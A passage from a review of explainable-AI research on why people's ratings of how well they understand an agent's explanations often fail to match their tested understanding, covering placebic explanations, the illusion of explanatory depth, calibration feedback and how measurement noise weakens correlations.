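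A safe path on the grid would reassure people even if the rule behind it also allowed unsafe ones. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) therefore proposes choosing examples on which two possible rules disagree. Suppose a delivery robot's user has approved a pickup followed by a delivery. The program's current rule would also allow two pickups followed by one delivery, but a rival rule would not, so the program asks the user about that sequence, and the user never has to read a formula. The method has not yet been tested with human users.

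Some researchers still rely on ratings. To evaluate *SpecSyn* (2026), a program that writes formal specifications for software, 17 graduate students rated how well specifications helped them understand code and captured what it was meant to do. They rated SpecSyn's output about as highly as the reference specifications, and the paper concludes that the output is useful for human understanding. But if people tend to approve the rules they are shown, they may also rate specifications with errors highly.

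An experiment planned in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) would test for this more directly. Readers will answer comprehension questions about formal specifications, including some that the specifications don't answer. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from their expectations instead of the text.

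## Explanations that satisfy people without informing them

The high ratings for SpecSyn's output could reflect what readers learned from the specifications or just how convincing the specifications looked. Researchers can try to separate the two with a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. If people rate it as highly as an informative one, their ratings don't depend on the information.

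### Advice on when to claim a pension

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, made this comparison with 189 people who decided when imaginary Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. People can claim it from age 62. Waiting raises the monthly payment until age 70 but leaves fewer years to collect it.

Everyone practised on ten cases. After each choice, they saw the best filing age and how many years they were off. One group of 63 saw nothing else. Another 63 also read a placebic explanation from an "AI agent", such as that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The remaining 63 read an informative explanation, such as that this person will live long and so should file late to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases, without explanations but with a bonus for accuracy.

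| Explanation | Average test error | Informative group's lead: error | Informative group's lead: bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years | p = 0.0733 | p = 0.0362 |
| Placebic | 3.05 years | p = 0.0025 | p = 0.0075 |
| Informative | 2.52 years | | |

Informative explanations clearly did better than placebic ones. Compared with giving no explanation, they led to higher bonuses but not lower average error, perhaps because large errors affect the two measures differently. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so an error of eight years reduced it no more than an error of four.

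After the test, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues combined the responses into three ratings and correlated them with test error. A negative correlation means people who gave higher ratings made smaller errors.

| Rating | Informative compared with placebic | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | Equivalent to within half a point (p = 0.048) | −0.07 |
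| How much the explanations helped | No clear difference (p = 0.091) | −0.32 |
| How well the practice prepared them | No clear difference (p = 0.451) | −0.39 |

The finding of equal satisfaction comes from the first row, where two of the three statements are about whether people enjoyed the agent or working with it. A pleasant but useless adviser could deserve a high score on those. The second rating is closer to self-reported understanding, since one of its statements is "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". The informative group led by 0.30 standard deviations on that rating (95% confidence interval roughly −0.05 to 0.65), compared with about 0.6 on test error. The study therefore can't rule out that people's sense of being helped rose about as much as their performance.

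The last two ratings do correlate with performance, but participants had seen their error after every test answer, so those who knew they had done well had a reason to say that the practice prepared them.

This experiment tests whether people learn a task from an agent. It does not test whether they know the agent's objective, since everyone knew the aim was the largest total payout.

### A photocopier and a diet app

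The idea of placebic information comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first, giving no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The share who agreed was:

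| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, but consider its content when compliance takes effort. Later writers often left out this condition and cited the study as proof that people will accept any reason.

The evidence is weak even for the original claim. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. In those groups, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. Across small and large favours combined, the rise was 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three further photocopier studies with somewhat different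 requests. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to the content. The two studies that also used requests from the original experiment did not reproduce its result.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, carried the idea over to software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. The placebic version asked for her age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The real version added that the algorithm used them to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake. Of the ten people in each group:

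| Response | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they had understood the data processing | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so 14 of the 20 people who read an explanation felt they had understood data processing that never took place. This also meant that Eiband and colleagues had no right answers to test anyone's knowledge against.

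The choice of salad is harder to interpret because the placebic text did make a claim, that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been acting on that claim. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues don't test their results for significance.

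### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
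3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain the device. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

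*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, also said they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual interpretation, that writing an explanation of a device exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of it. A failed explanation may instead make people more modest in general, in which case a lower rating doesn't show that someone has found a particular gap.

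Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model that estimated the risk of a borrower defaulting on a loan. The explanations showed how much each of the borrower's characteristics raised or lowered the estimate from the average risk of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered it by 7 percentage points. Because the characteristics interact, the same number of dependants can have a different effect for someone else.

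Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages, with these averages:

| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
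| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions about what the model would predict. On average, people got 2.85 right with a researcher and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

Taking the test did not lower any group's average rating of their own understanding. Online, ratings hardly changed until participants saw their results, and then 67% of them lowered their rating. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only when a researcher was present, and those participants also spent more time on it (10.9 minutes compared with 6.7). Answering questions apparently isn't enough to make people notice what they don't know, and explaining may work only if they make an effort.

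The fall in ratings doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were too high. Chromik and colleagues had defined level 4 as believing that one understands the relative importance of the borrower's characteristics. A person can understand that and still fail to place a borrower's risk within a range of 20 percentage points, as most of the questions required. Online participants lowered their ratings even when they got five of the eight questions right, which is well above chance, so some may have overcorrected. The explanations had also raised online ratings from 4.33 to 4.75, but everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the study can't show whether that rise was justified.

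### Reasons borrowed from human players

A placebic explanation has no useful content, but even a detailed explanation may have little to do with how the agent made its decision. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible explanations, which make sense to users, and faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual reasoning. Explanations that are plausible but not faithful can give people a wrong mental model of the system and unwarranted trust in it.

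In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) define rationalization as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had done it. They don't require these explanations to be faithful, arguing that people don't always know why they acted, yet others still learn something from the reasons they give.

Researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played *Frogger*, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and collected 225 moves with spoken reasons. They used these to write a grammar, a set of rules for which kinds of sentence suit which situations, and generated many more examples from it. They then trained a neural network to translate a move, together with the scene before and after it, into a sentence. The network's sentences matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of new cases, depending on the map. This score measures how well the sentences fit the situation,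 but doesn't show whether they gave the agent's reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues had 53 adults watch three robots fetch food in a redesigned version of the game. The robots moved identically, but one gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed only numbers. Viewers ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were. The rationalizing robot ranked significantly higher than the one that announced its moves (p = 0.0059) and the one that displayed numbers (p < 0.001). One viewer wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot", and another that its remarks let them "get into" its mind.

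Nobody asked the viewers to predict what any of the robots would do. The rationalizations might have helped them predict if the agent tended to act as a human player would in the same position, but they could also mislead. For example, the parcel robot might take its detour and say, in words learned from human couriers, that it didn't want to disturb anyone. That explanation fits the scene, but a viewer who believes it will wrongly expect a detour even when only one person is in the corridor.

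### Why ratings can rise without knowledge

One possible cause is fluency, where people mistake the ease of reading an explanation for understanding the agent. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants had a good grasp of what the explanations they found easiest to understand stated, but a poor grasp of what those explanations left unspecified. The comparison between formal rules and their English translations is the cleanest because only the wording differed. People judged the English translations no more accurately than the formal rules and preferred them only slightly, so fluency alone may not have a large effect. The preference for rationalizations is weaker evidence because those robots' explanations differed in content as well as style.

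The mere presence of an explanation can't be the general reason for high ratings, though it could explain the diet app results. In the larger pension study, Shymanski and colleagues predicted that people with placebic explanations would be more satisfied with the practice than people with none, but found no significant difference (p = 0.607). In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI prediction to help them. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with a bogus explanation than when it had none. In the study of altered Pac-Man images, people with explanations were also less satisfied than people without.

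A third account is that people mistake understanding a part for understanding the whole. Chromik and colleagues list this among the causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. Someone who can name a device's main components, for example, may assume they know how it works. All six participants who thought aloud in Chromik and colleagues' study realised that the borrowers' characteristics interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some used a few striking cases to build rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, without noticing that another characteristic also mattered. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites other studies in which users formed beliefs about a whole model from explanations of single predictions.

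This account also fits the next-action text in Ms. Pac-Man, which people rated almost as highly as the clips. The text told them exactly what the agent would do next, and they may have been rating how well they understood that. The wording of a question can encourage such answers. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* notes that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the mechanism. Someone who says they understand a robot may likewise mean only that they know how to work beside it. Their rating would then be accurate, but it would measure a different kind of understanding from the test.

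People may also mistake information they could easily look up for their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests this as one cause of the illusion of explanatory depth, and names search engines and AI as sources of such information. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that interacting with ChatGPT increases the illusion. If a robot's explanation is still on the screen when people rate their understanding, they may count knowledge they won't have once the explanation is gone.

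The remaining account is that people overrate their understanding because nothing has shown them to be wrong. Ratings fell sharply after Chromik and colleagues revealed the test results, which supports this account, as does the correlation between ratings and performance in the pension study. But the pension participants knew their errors and still did not rate informative explanations clearly above placebic ones. Each person saw only their own score, not the score they would have had with a different explanation, so they could not tell how much the explanation had contributed.

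These causes can operate together, and most of the experiments don't separate them. The pension study, for instance, used plain English for both kinds of explanation, so fluency would also predict equal satisfaction with the agent.

### Correcting confidence with feedback

If people are overconfident because nobody has corrected them, regular feedback should help. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are You Really Sure?*, using a task without a robot in which participants predicted people's incomes from their profiles. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence and underconfidence both count as errors, so they can't cancel out.

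The 241 participants each made 20 predictions under one of four conditions. The control group only stated their confidence. A second group also had to consider why each answer might be wrong, and a third could bet on their answers. The feedback group first made 20 extra predictions, and after each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. They also got a summary of their accuracy at each level of confidence, but no feedback during the main task.

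Feedback and considering the opposite significantly reduced calibration error compared with the control group, but betting did not. Considering the opposite was more mentally demanding, while feedback did not make the task less pleasant. The control group was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than members of either improved group rated theirs. Asking people whether their confidence is justified evidently doesn't solve misplaced confidence.

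Some of the benefit may have come from practice. The feedback group had seen 20 more right answers than the others, and it was more accurate than the control group in the main task. An overconfident person who gets more answers right becomes better calibrated without any change in confidence.

Feedback can also improve calibration without helping people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, since they may lower all their confidence ratings. Ma and colleagues counted confident errors and unconfident right answers, and neither count differed significantly between the groups. Feedback brought overall confidence closer to overall accuracy, but there is no clear evidence that it helped people spot their mistakes.

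A further experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When people also received advice from an AI model, calibrating their confidence made them less likely to reject correct advice and improved their decisions, but it did not make them less likely to follow wrong advice.

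## How much of the gap could come from the measurements

Fluency, missing feedback and the other causes discussed above can explain the gap only if ratings and understanding really do diverge. A sceptic can reply that ratings and short tests are both imprecise. Two imprecise measures correlate only weakly even when the things they measure are closely related, so people may judge their own understanding better than the studies show.

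### How noise weakens a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them:

reliability = variation between people / (variation between people + random error)

A reliability of 1 means that a second test would put people in the same order, and 0 means that their order is pure luck. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula for the effect on a correlation, which statisticians call attenuation:

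observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the rating)

Suppose the true correlation between self-rated and actual understanding is 0.6, a short test has a reliability of 0.3 and the rating has one of 0.6:

0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.25

A researcher who took the correlation of 0.25 at face value would conclude that ratings account for about 6% of the variation in understanding, when the true figure is 36%.

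Short tests are unreliable because luck moves their scores so much. If someone has a 35% chance of getting each of four questions right, the standard deviation of their score is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 4) ≈ 0.24, or 24 percentage points. Among people with exactly this level of understanding, about 18% would get nothing right and 13% would get three or four right. More questions help, as long as they resemble the first four:

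| Questions | Standard deviation from luck | Reliability | Observed correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 0.30 | 0.25 | 119 |
| 12 | 14 points | 0.56 | 0.35 | 63 |
| 24 | 10 points | 0.72 | 0.39 | 49 |

The last column gives the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. With perfect measures, it would need only about 20.

The Ms. Pac-Man study asked four questions per explanation. With the clips, 9 people got none right, 24 got one, 23 got two, 33 got three and 11 got all four. These scores have a reliability of roughly 0.35, by a standard formula for right-or-wrong tests. If the understanding ratings had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect relationship between rated and actual understanding would have appeared as a correlation of about 0.46. With the other three explanations, scores varied about as much as they would by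 luck alone, so no rating could have predicted who would do well. Towers and colleagues suggest asking ten or twelve questions about each explanation in future.

Reliability also falls when people are alike. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters who compare conditions want everyone to respond the same way, whereas researchers who compare people need them to differ. If an explanation helps everyone equally, its effect is easy to detect by comparing groups, but it leaves few differences between people for self-ratings to predict. A study that gives good evidence about which explanation works better can therefore be a poor test of whether people know how well they have understood.

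Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula. With the reliabilities from the example, the correlation of 0.159 between people's average confidence and their accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study would become 0.37. The 95% confidence interval would also widen, from [−0.04, 0.34] to [−0.09, 0.80], so the correction doesn't make it any more certain that a relationship exists.

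Correcting for unreliability does not always close the gap. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* examines tasks in which distracting information makes people both slower and less accurate. The correction raised a typical correlation between the two effects from about 0.3 to about 0.5, which is still modest for two measures of the same performance.

### Other ways to find a gap that isn't there

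A test may cover something the explanation never conveyed. Someone who reads that the parcel robot will turn left can truthfully say they understand what it is about to do and still not know why. If the test is about the robot's goal, their rating will look too high. Extra questions about the goal would make the test more reliable but wouldn't fix this mismatch.

Scores near the bottom or top of their range can also hide differences. If a task is so hard that everyone guesses, a slightly better explanation won't raise scores (a floor effect), and if nearly everyone is already right, scores have little room to rise (a ceiling effect). Ratings may still differ in both cases, because people can find one explanation easier to use than another even if their answers don't change. Ratings can reach a ceiling too, although the satisfaction ratings for reward bars in Pac-Man didn't, since they averaged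 less than 5.4 out of 7.

Small studies can also create false gaps, because researchers may read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In the motorway experiment with reward bars, each of the four groups had about 32 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of about half a standard deviation, so ratings could rise by nearly that much without producing a significant difference.

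Noise also makes true differences harder to detect. With a rating reliability of 0.6, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.39, and the number of people needed to detect it rises from about 126 to 210.

Researchers also can't infer a gap from one significant result and one non-significant one; they have to test the difference between the two effects. Suppose that, with 32 people per group, an explanation raises test scores by 0.5 standard deviations (p = 0.05) and ratings by 0.3 (p = 0.23). The effects differ by only 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.3, so they could easily be the same size. These results therefore don't establish that the explanation improved understanding without people noticing.

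Ratings are harder to interpret when each group sees only one explanation. One group may rate a text 4 out of 5 because it is clear for a text, while another may rate reward bars 4 because they are clear for a chart. If both groups had seen both explanations, they might have given the text 3 and the bars 5. The equal ratings would then reflect people's expectations more than their ability to judge explanations.

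Random error can even make people look overconfident. Imagine that half of someone's answers deserve 80% confidence and half deserve 40%, but that they pick the wrong one of these two numbers a quarter of the time. Of the answers they mark 80%, the share that is right will be

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

They seem overconfident by 10 points on these answers and, by the same reasoning, underconfident by 10 points on those they mark 40%. Their average confidence still equals their average accuracy, so researchers should compare the two averages before concluding that someone is overconfident.

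### What measurement error can't explain

Random error makes averages less precise but doesn't push them in any particular direction. Karvelis and Diaconescu note that it leaves the expected difference between two groups' raw averages unchanged. So when many people rate two explanations almost the same but do much better on the test with one of them, noise is unlikely to account for the gap.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study, for example, the clips' lead in accuracy over the next-action text is about seven times its standard error. If the ratings had a standard deviation of around one point, the true difference between their average ratings is unlikely to be more than about a third of a point. The same 100 people rated both, so a lack of comparison can't explain the gap either.

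People may have rated how well they understood the agent's next move rather than its goal, in which case the ratings and the test measured different things. Their answers would then be more reasonable, but the ratings would still mislead a designer who used them to choose an explanation of the goal.

Noise would also usually produce the opposite pattern across studies. Short tests are probably noisier than ratings, so noise should hide a real rise in scores more often than a real rise in ratings. But in the experiments with reward bars, scores clearly improved while ratings stayed flat.

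Noise pulls correlations and standardised differences towards zero, so it can't account for a clear reversal. People who saw altered Pac-Man images learned more about the agents' objectives than the control group, but were less satisfied. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports a similar reversal outside robotics. People answered eight questions about how well they keep track of their own thinking. Their answers had good internal consistency (0.86), but people who rated themselves higher tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on a reasoning test. The questionnaire showed no relationship with other measures of the same skill.

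### The case for ratings

One defence of ratings is that researchers often collect them at the wrong moment. The evidence comes from usability testing, in which people try to complete tasks with a product. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, reanalysed the raw data of 73 studies and found a correlation of only 0.16 between satisfaction and how well people did. But two performance measures, errors and time, also had a correlation of only 0.25, so the low correlation with satisfaction doesn't show that ratings are the weak measure.

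*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) found much stronger relationships in 90 usability tests. Correlations between the measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.60 when people rated each task separately, but only from 0.16 to 0.24 when they gave one satisfaction rating at the end of the test. Studies of robots and agents that ask for a single final rating may likewise underestimate how much people know about their own performance.

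However, usability tests make self-assessment fairly easy, because people can usually see whether they have booked the ticket or found the page. They get no such signal when they guess an agent's goal. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people rated their confidence after every answer, yet their ratings barely differed between right and wrong answers.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, built a longer questionnaire and compared participants' scores on it with their performance. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather but is allergic to spring flowers. A virtual agent, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question. In seven of the eight groups, it also gave an explanation, which could be a sentence, a flow chart, similar past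 cases or a table of probabilities. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and any explanation it gave for those supported the wrong answer.

The questionnaire has 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning," each with seven levels of agreement. Participants filled it in after five practice questions without explanations, and again at the end. Silva and colleagues adjusted the final scores for the first ones, which reduces the influence of people's habits in using rating scales.

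Questionnaire scores correlated with trust in the agent (0.56) and with a better opinion of its social competence (0.43), but much more weakly with the number of right answers (0.15, p = 0.01). If the reliability were 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.3 for the 14 questions, correcting for noise would raise the 0.15 only to about 0.31. Participants also saw the right answer and their running score after every question, an advantage that most people in studies of agents lack.

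The type of explanation affected questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on accuracy. Explanations that described what would have led to a different answer averaged 177 points out of 210, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for tables of probabilities. With only about 36 people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences in accuracy. Even so, Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that explainability improves performance. Their evidence is that people who rated the explanations highly did slightly better, but doing well could also have led people to give higher ratings.

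For each question, participants also rated whether they understood the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion and whether they agreed with it. Rated understanding correlated at 0.79 with agreement but only 0.13 with accuracy. People apparently said they understood the agent mostly when they thought it was right. Asking after every question didn't produce the stronger relationship that Sauro and Lewis found. However, a single right-or-wrong answer is a noisy measure, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.13.

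Wording also affected the ratings. One group read sentences such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer", and another saw a table with the same percentage and the percentages for the other options. The sentences received much higher ratings for understanding (p < 0.001), although they contained less information.

The study is limited as evidence about robots' objectives. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the agent had no real reasoning for anyone to understand. The test also measured how well people answered questions with the agent's help, which they could do without knowing anything about how the agent worked.

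The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which measured accuracy, response time and satisfaction together. In six experiments, people used written rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. One rule might be that an alien wants spices when it is calm. Nobody could know about the aliens beforehand, so everyone had to rely on the rules. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task.

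They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often terms were repeated. After each answer, and before learning whether it was right, people rated how easy the explanation had been to use. The results for new concepts show the general pattern:

| Measure | Effect of each extra concept |
|---|---|
| Time to a right answer | About 6 seconds longer |
| Difficulty rating (1 to 5) | 0.18 to 0.25 points higher |
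| Accuracy | No significant effect |

A designer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the complicated rules were as good as the simple ones, but the ratings showed that people found them harder to use. Accuracy may also have stayed level only because people could take as long as they needed. The experimenters had told them to put accuracy before speed, and in pilot studies time limits made people much less accurate. Someone supervising a moving robot might well make mistakes when using an explanation that feels hard to use.

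Ratings and accuracy did agree on which questions were harder. When people had to judge whether a change in the situation would alter the outcome, rather than apply the rules directly, they rated the questions as more difficult, took longer to answer and generally got more wrong.

Lage and colleagues caution that online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so their satisfaction may reflect pay as well as mental effort. The rules also gave participants all the information they needed to answer. When people have to infer an agent's goal from incomplete evidence, they can reach a wrong answer quickly and find the task easy.

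In other fields, questionnaires sometimes do better than tests. *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?* describes research on about 1,500 people in which questionnaires predicted how often people took risks in real life better than laboratory tasks did, and gave more consistent results when repeated. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires also predicted outcomes for pupils in low-income French schools better than a behavioural task did. One reason is that a questionnaire can draw on how someone usually behaves, while a task records behaviour on one occasion. But people have had years to observe their own habits, whereas participants in robot studies have often known the agent for only a few minutes.

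Ratings are most useful when researchers want to know about a person's experience. People can report how much effort an explanation took, whether they liked it and whether they would use it again. Their willingness to use it matters because even an accurate chart is little use to an operator who finds it too tiresome to keep open. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings alongside tests partly because ratings indicate how willing people are to adopt an explanation.

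### An experiment that could separate the causes

Gyevnar and Towers advise researchers to start with what an explanation is for and who will use it. Besides prediction tasks and goal identification, they suggest asking developers who are looking for faults what the agent's sub-goal is, meaning what it is trying to do over the next few steps. The parcel robot's sub-goal might be to get round a group of people before turning back towards the office. An explanation may already state the next action or the overall goal, and asking about the sub-goal avoids this problem. However, researchers have no agreed way to define a sub-goal and may have to label each situation by hand.

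When people work with an agent, researchers can instead measure how much the team achieves, how long it takes and how often the partners get in each other's way. But a team can do well without any explanation, and response times are noisy.

They also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, and suggest that a plain statement of the agent's next action could sometimes serve as the baseline instead. This works for test scores, but it is a bad baseline for ratings because people rated the next-action text in Ms. Pac-Man highly. The comparison group should see only the agent's behaviour.

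An experiment with the parcel robot could combine these proposals with the lessons of the earlier studies. Researchers would train several robots on different objectives and show everyone the same recorded trips. One group would see only the trips, another would also read a placebic explanation, and a third would read a real one. In each group, half the participants would learn whether their answers to the practice questions were right.

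Everyone would then take a test without feedback, with perhaps 24 questions about the robots' goals and 24 about their next moves in new situations. They would state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, so that researchers could measure both calibration and discrimination. Before the test, participants would rate separately how well they understood the goals, how well they could predict the next moves, how much effort the explanation took and whether they would use it again. Each possible cause of the gap predicts a different result:

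| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Short, noisy tests | Ratings correlate more strongly with all 24 answers than with any four |
| Ratings that respond to the presence of an explanation | Placebic text raises ratings but not scores |
| No chance to check answers | Ratings match scores better after practice with feedback |
| Ratings of a different kind of understanding | Each rating predicts its own test better than the other test |

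More than one of these results could occur. The experiment would need about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, or about 105 if the measure had a reliability of 0.6. Detecting the effect of feedback would take even more people, because an estimate of how much feedback changes the difference between two groups has twice the standard error of the difference itself.

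Before collecting any data, the researchers should choose the main comparisons, plan a direct test of whether an explanation affects scores more than ratings, and decide how close two explanations' ratings must be to count as equal. They should also apply the same exclusion rules to every group, which was not done in the study of altered Pac-Man images. They would remove careless participants from all three groups by checking whether people had watched the recorded trips.
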